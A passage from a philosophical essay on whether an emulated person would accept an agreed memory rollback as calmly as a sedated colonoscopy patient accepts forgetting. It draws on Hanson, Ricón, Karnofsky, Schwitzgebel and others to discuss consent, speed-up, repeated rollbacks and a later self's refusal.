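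Some patients who hear all this will choose differently. *Iatrogenic Torture*, a first-person article in *Philosophy Now*, describes refusing an amnesia-causing sedative because the doctor's assurances about forgotten pain were not convincing. It argues that doctors should ask each patient, who can then decide "by his or her own philosophical lights." To do that, a patient needs her doctor to tell her that she may be in pain and then forget it, not just that she "probably won't remember much of this."

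## Would an emulated person take an agreed rollback as calmly?

Nobody has emulated a person, so any answer has to rest on argument. After an agreed rollback, an emulated person would probably be about as calm as a colonoscopy patient, because she would have expected the gap and people around her could explain it. She would probably be less calm while waiting for the rollback, because she would be clear-headed, remember everything she had done so far, and know that she was about to lose those memories.

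### Before and after the gap

Suppose the emulated person is an engineer. A company wants her to check a secret design but doesn't want her to remember it, so she agrees to work on it for an hour and then let an operator roll her back. The table compares her morning with the colonoscopy patient's.

| Time | Colonoscopy patient | Emulated engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Stores the consent talk | Stores the consent talk |
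| 9:15 | A nurse injects midazolam | An operator saves her state |
| 9:15 to 10:15 | Awake and talking, but stores very little | Awake and working, and stores everything |
| 10:15 | The drug is wearing off, and she gradually starts storing memories again | The operator deletes the hour and restores the 9:15 state |
| 10:30 | Remembers the talk, and may keep scraps or implicit traces of the hour | Remembers the talk, and keeps no trace of the hour |

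By 10:30 the two women are in much the same position. If patients stay calm mainly because they have a harmless explanation for the missing time, the engineer should stay calm too.

People who write about emulation often describe it from this later standpoint. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Holden Karnofsky invents Alice, whose doctors slice up her brain, scan it and run it on a computer. She tells a friend that she fell asleep under anesthetic and woke up somewhere else, much as she had after other procedures. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious robot who dies in a parachuting accident in August and is restored from a backup made in March. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Neither story describes how it would feel to wait for a planned rollback.

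At 10:10, five minutes before the rollback, the engineer has just found a flaw in the design. She is rather proud of finding it and knows she is about to forget it. The patient, at the same point, probably doesn't realize that she will forget the conversation she is having.

The hour also ends more abruptly for the engineer. The patient's thoughts continue into the recovery room as the midazolam wears off, even if she remembers few of them. The engineer's last thoughts are not continued, because the restored person resumes from 9:15.

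She might still not mind. People forget nearly everything about an ordinary day within a few months, and knowing this doesn't spoil the day for them. An hour spent checking drawings may be no great loss. But we can't learn from sedated patients whether she would feel this way, because the drug is calming them.

### The forgotten party

The economist Robin Hanson predicts that emulated people would take this sort of ending in their stride. He made the argument in a 2016 blog post, *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, and repeats it in a TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*

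He asks the audience to imagine that, at the start of a party, they take a drug that will stop them from ever remembering it. Toward the end of the party, a guest could decide that she is about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember any of it. Or she could tell herself, "I will go on tomorrow. I just won't remember what I did."

Hanson thinks an emulated person has the same two options when a copy she made of herself for a short task ends. He calls emulated people "ems" and these temporary copies "spurs." In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of emulated workers, spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take about an hour as the spur experiences it. When a spur ends, ems regard it as a part of themselves they have chosen not to remember.

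The party matches the engineer's hour better than a colonoscopy does, because the guest knows late in the evening that she will forget it. But Hanson says only that he has heard some people do this, and he offers no evidence about how they feel. The drugs that could cause such a memory gap, such as alcohol and benzodiazepines, also tend to relax people, so interviews with real guests would have the same weakness as interviews with sedated patients.

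He is also predicting how a society would develop, not claiming that the relaxed attitude is correct. He expects ems to adopt it "because it helps them get along." In a longer talk about the book, he adds that a competitive world selects for that attitude. According to a review of the book on the blog Slate Star Codex, this would happen because at least some ems would not mind deletion and would volunteer for short tasks that end in it. Employers would keep copying them, and the economy would leave the others behind.

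In such a world, a survey of ems would probably find nearly all of them calm about deletion, because the ones who minded would have few copies to take part. The dental study in Manchester had a milder version of this problem, since it left out the teenagers who refused the needle. Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and less neurotic than people today. So even if he is right about them, an ordinary woman facing her first rollback might be terrified.

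### Ricón's objection

Shortly after Hanson's post, Ricón argued on his blog Nintil that forgetting a party differs in structure from ending a copy, so a person can be relaxed about one but not the other.

He sets out Hanson's argument as a chain of cases. In the first, a person goes to a party and forgets it. In the last, an em copies herself and carries on with her day while the copy does some work and ends. Hanson connects them with a middle case, which he describes both as a person travelling to a distant place and later forgetting what she did there, and as the original em sleeping in storage while her copy works and then ends. If these are the same case, anyone who thinks nobody dies at the party should also think nobody dies when the copy ends.

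Ricón draws the two descriptions as diagrams. The traveler appears as a single line from beginning to end, while the stored em and her copy appear as two lines, one of which stops. He concludes that the descriptions don't match, and that a person can consistently believe the copy dies and the party guest does not. He doesn't claim to have proved that the copy dies, and he accepts that it is equally coherent to say that nobody dies in either case, or that somebody dies in both.

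A rollback closely matches the second description. The engineer's 9:15 state stays in storage while she works, and at 10:15 the line that has been working stops. So Hanson and Ricón disagree about the step that would settle whether her rollback is a kind of forgetting.

Ricón treats the lines as separate people because a person's brain stays fairly constant over time, which makes it plausible to think of her as distinct from her copies. This reasoning works well when the copy runs on a different computer. But an operator could load the 9:15 state back into the computer the engineer had been using all along, and her hardware would then be as constant as a party guest's brain. It would be odd for her to be terrified of a rollback on the machine next to hers if she was calm about one on her own.

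A better reason to distinguish the two cases is that the later person has a different origin in each. The patient in the recovery room is a continuation of the patient on the table, with a sore abdomen, some fentanyl in her blood, and possibly some implicit memory. The restored engineer comes from a file that the operator saved before the hour began, so she would be exactly the same if the hour had never happened.

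It is less clear that this difference should frighten her. Suppose a new version of midazolam also removed every implicit trace of a procedure. Patients would probably welcome it, and few would conclude that they died during each colonoscopy.

Parfit's account of his sleeping pills also makes the two cases look more alike. He writes in *Reasons and Persons* that if he solved a practical problem during the half hour he was going to forget, he would have to write himself a letter saying what to do, as if to somebody else. The engineer would have to do the same with the flaw she found. For practical purposes, both have the same relationship with whoever wakes up next.

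### Whether going back to a backup is a kind of death

Some people think an emulated person who goes back to a backup has died. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson wrote that soldiers who had recently made a backup need not fear death. Sonya Mann quotes this passage in the newsletter Exolymph and disagrees. "Reverting to a previous copy is not the same as continuing to live," she writes. She argues that the soldier who made the backup is still dead, and that each copy of a person would have its own pain, joy and strong desire to survive. A similar post, *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat*, imagines someone who makes a backup before going rafting on lava. The writer claims not to care whether a "me-like being" exists in the future.

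Several of Mann's readers replied that people already lose consciousness every night and don't fear it. She answered that after sleep she is still in the same body, but admitted that this raised further questions she couldn't answer. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* makes the readers' point with a more dramatic example, in which a doctor plans to cool a patient's brain to 10 degrees Celsius, where neurons stop communicating, and expects the patient to wake up as if from ordinary anesthesia.

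These comparisons are good evidence that people can accept a complete interruption, but they don't involve the memory loss that makes a rollback different. The sleeper and the chilled patient both wake with the memories they had when the interruption began, whereas the engineer wakes without her memories of the last hour.

Another of Mann's readers suggested that deleting the original one second after copying it would amount to forgetting one second. Most people would probably be less willing to call that a death than the loss of ten years. Schwitzgebel concludes that death would become a matter of degree. He thinks Shriya's loss of five months is something to mourn, though it may be more like amnesia than dying. If her last backup had been ten years old, she would have lost much more. If it dated from when she was five, restoring it would be close to ordinary death, since the child would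 probably grow into a very different person. On this view, the engineer's loss of an hour is very far from death.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist whom Mann also quotes, thinks murder is so serious because it destroys something nobody can recover "even in principle." Deleting five of ten copies of an AI program seems to him "at most like assault." By that standard a rollback would be minor, since the operator can recover almost all of the engineer, though the erased hour has no other copy and is lost for good.

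The operator could avoid even that loss by saving the 10:15 state before restoring the earlier one. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. Colonoscopy patients can't do this. An engineer who dreaded the rollback might feel better knowing that the 10:15 state was saved, though it would do her little good unless somebody ran it again.

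Nearly anyone who could believe Karnofsky's view would be calm about a rollback. In *What counts as death?*, he argues that he stops existing at every moment and that a new, very similar person replaces him. He cares about these future people much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality and will continue his relationships and projects. He says he wouldn't mind if someone vaporized him and made a copy elsewhere. On this view, a rollback is one more replacement by a slightly different person.

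He presents this as "how things feel to me" and expects many people to find it horrifying at first, so we can't infer from it how most people would react. His view also doesn't imply that erased time is unimportant. If the engineer cares about her future selves as friends, she should care whether the one who lives through the erased hour is in pain, and whether the rollback sets back a project or relationship that matters to her.

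### Three weeks in five hours

When a sedated patient forgets half an hour, half an hour has passed on the clock. But an operator can run an emulated person faster than a biological one, so a rollback could erase more time from that person's life than has passed on the clock.

Suppose the company needs the engineer for three weeks and runs her at 100 times human speed. Those 504 hours take about five hours of real time. She starts at 9:15 on Monday morning and lives through three weeks of work, meals, sleep and conversation. The operator restores her at about 2:15 that afternoon. The table gives the results for other speeds.

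| Speed | Time she lives through and loses | Time that passes outside |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 100 times faster | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| 1,000 times faster | 3 weeks | 30 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 3 weeks | 1.8 seconds |

Hanson expects 1,000 times human speed to be typical and a million times to be possible. At the typical speed, the engineer would live through her three weeks in about half an hour of clock time, which is about as long as the gap that a colonoscopy patient forgets. An operator could truthfully tell her that she would be away for that half hour.

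Whether the restored engineer's gap counts as brief depends on who is judging it. She will care mostly about outside time, because it determines how much she has to catch up on. If five hours have passed, she has a few messages to answer. Shriya's gap was five months in both her own experience and outside time, so she had to learn about everything that had happened since March and retake a knitting course.

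For the engineer at the end of her third week, the time she has lived through is what matters. She is about to lose three weeks of learning and of getting to know her colleagues, and it is no comfort that much less time has passed outside. Lived time is also the right measure of any harm, so if the work made her miserable, she was miserable for three weeks.

The people close to her may live at yet another speed. If her husband is also an emulation running at 100 times human speed, he has lived through those three weeks too. If he spent them with her, he remembers three weeks of their marriage that she doesn't. If he spent them apart from her, he has missed her for three weeks, while she thinks she saw him this morning.

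Hanson notices a version of this problem in his longer talk. People get annoyed when someone forgets what they said, so he suggests copying a whole team together and ending them together. A company could roll back a whole team for the same reason. But then none of the engineer's colleagues could tell her what had happened. She would have to rely on records, which the company might not let her see if the project was secret.

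A fair consent form would therefore give both figures. "You will be away for five hours" is true, but a person who read only that might agree to a rollback she would refuse if she knew it meant losing three weeks of her life.

### Hundreds of rollbacks, and weeks worth keeping

Slate Star Codex describes a surgeon whose employer saves her state after one good night's rest. When she gets tired, she finishes her current operation, and the employer deletes her and restarts the rested version, so it never has to let her sleep again. If she ran at human speed and worked 12-hour shifts back to back, she would work 730 shifts in a year and remember none of them.

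Each time the surgeon wakes, she thinks it is the same morning. She would be as calm the 730th time as the first, because she doesn't know about the others unless somebody tells her. Unlike a person who has several colonoscopies, she can't learn from experience that the gap is harmless. She also can't get used to the end of a shift, so if the last ten minutes frighten her, they will frighten her just as much every time.

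Each rollback erases only 12 hours of her life, but after a year of them she is also a year behind everybody else. Her friends have changed jobs and had children since what she thinks was last night. A person might agree to any one of these rollbacks but refuse a whole year of them, so consent to the first shouldn't count as consent to the rest.

Hanson's example of a plumber shows how misleading a worker's own report could be. Each day for 20 years, the plumber makes 1,000 copies of himself. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. He therefore remembers working two hours a day and having the rest of each day free. If he took no days off, there are about 7.3 million jobs he doesn't remember. He could honestly call his life easy because he remembers only one job in every 1,000.

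The value of what a person loses matters as much as the amount. A patient given midazolam loses little from the missing half hour, because she learned almost nothing during it. The engineer learns normally and can change a good deal in three weeks. She might become much better at her job, make a close friend, or forgive her brother for something he did years ago.

The restored engineer would still be angry with him. She could read a letter from herself explaining why she forgave him, and it might persuade her again, but she would have to forgive him a second time. A patient who forgets a conversation with a nurse loses nothing comparable. The comparison with sedation is probably weakest here, because patients are calm about losing time they mostly wanted to lose or didn't care about.

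If the three weeks were awful, the engineer might look forward to the rollback, as frightened dental patients look forward to forgetting. Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya becoming deeply depressed and ending her life in the hope that a version of her from before the depression will do better. He asks whether that would be suicide and leaves the question open. A depressed emulated person offered a rollback as a treatment might well accept, and her restored self might be grateful. But an operator could use the promise of a rollback to justify giving her terrible work.

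The philosopher Anders Sandberg, whose chapter in *Intelligence Unbound* has a section on distressed versions of emulations, has proposed that, as a precaution, researchers should assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly. An operator who followed this rule could not excuse the engineer's misery by saying that she may not feel it. Anyone who thinks forgotten pain still matters would also reject the plan to erase her memory of it as an excuse.

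### When the later self refuses

Suppose the engineer says on her last day that she has changed her mind and wants to go on as she is. Three weeks have passed for her since she agreed to the rollback, but less than five hours have passed for the operator.

Karnofsky's second sketch describes a similar refusal. A man with a deadline arranges a temporary copy of himself, but only half listens while the company explains how it works. He wakes up in a hotel room, joins a video call with himself, and learns that he is the copy. "I didn't want to BE the copy!" he protests. The original tells him that he will go to sleep tonight and carry on tomorrow with everything except today's memories. The copy thinks this might still be dying. Eventually the original offers him other choices, such as retiring to a slower-running community or staying on as a kind of identical twin who can never again make a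 temporary copy.

Karnofsky thinks most people would think through this argument before signing up, and that the company should ideally require a consultation. That would prevent some refusals. But the engineer could have thought carefully about losing three weeks and still not have known what would happen in them.

The engineer's refusal should carry more weight than that of the colonoscopy patient who asks her doctor to stop, because the engineer is sober, remembers exactly what she agreed to, and knows more than she did when she agreed.

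Honoring her refusal would be easier than honoring the copy's in Karnofsky's story, where two men end up sharing a job and a family. If the operator leaves the engineer's saved state in storage, there is still only one of her, and she goes home three weeks older. The stored version isn't running, so it isn't waiting for or missing anything. It doesn't lose its future either, because without the rollback it would have become the same slightly older person.

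The company has a legitimate complaint, since it showed her a secret design only because she was going to forget it. It could ask her to return her fee and sign a confidentiality agreement, as human engineers do. If that isn't enough, she could agree to let the operator pause her until the design is public. She would fall months behind the outside world, but she would keep her memories of the three weeks. Some people would prefer that, and others would rather give up those memories and go home the same day.

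Someone who sided with Hanson might reply that people need to be able to make binding agreements. If ems could always back out, nobody would trust them with secrets, and the engineer would lose work she wanted. She might even have written, "I'll probably object at the end, so please ignore me." The concern is reasonable, but when someone breaks a contract to work, courts usually make them pay compensation rather than force them to do the work. The case for compensation is stronger here, because carrying out this contract means deleting the person who objects to it. Anyone who agrees with Mann would call that killing her. Even if it is only forgetting, the company would be overriding a refusal, as staff did with the Drugs.com patient.

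If the operator ignored her objection, the restored engineer would not remember making it. A recording of her pleading to stay might upset her, but the operator would have an obvious reason not to show it.

Hanson also imagines a citizen who doubts the president's secret reasons for a war. Copies of both go into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains everything and the citizen's copy sends out a single yes or no before both copies end. Just before the rollback, the engineer could likewise send out a single yes or no on whether she still agrees, which would reveal nothing about the design. Her answer should go to someone independent who could stop the rollback, because the company would have a reason to ignore a "no."

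The opposite problem is whether the restored person must keep promises she doesn't remember making. Schwitzgebel's Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, and her restored self dreads the idea. He thinks she should perhaps keep the promise if the backup was five months old, but maybe not if it was five years old. An agreed rollback makes this easier, because the engineer can decide beforehand whether to make promises during the three weeks, and can warn people that she will forget any she makes.

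Crimes are a harder case. Shriya's restored self could argue that nobody would blame her for what the first Shriya did in July if her March backup had been installed in a second body immediately, and that a delay in installing it shouldn't change this. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post replied that letting her off would allow people to commit a crime and then restore themselves from a backup made before it. The reply is especially strong for announced rollbacks, because the engineer would know exactly when she was going to forget and could plan a theft around it, whereas Shriya didn't expect her accident.
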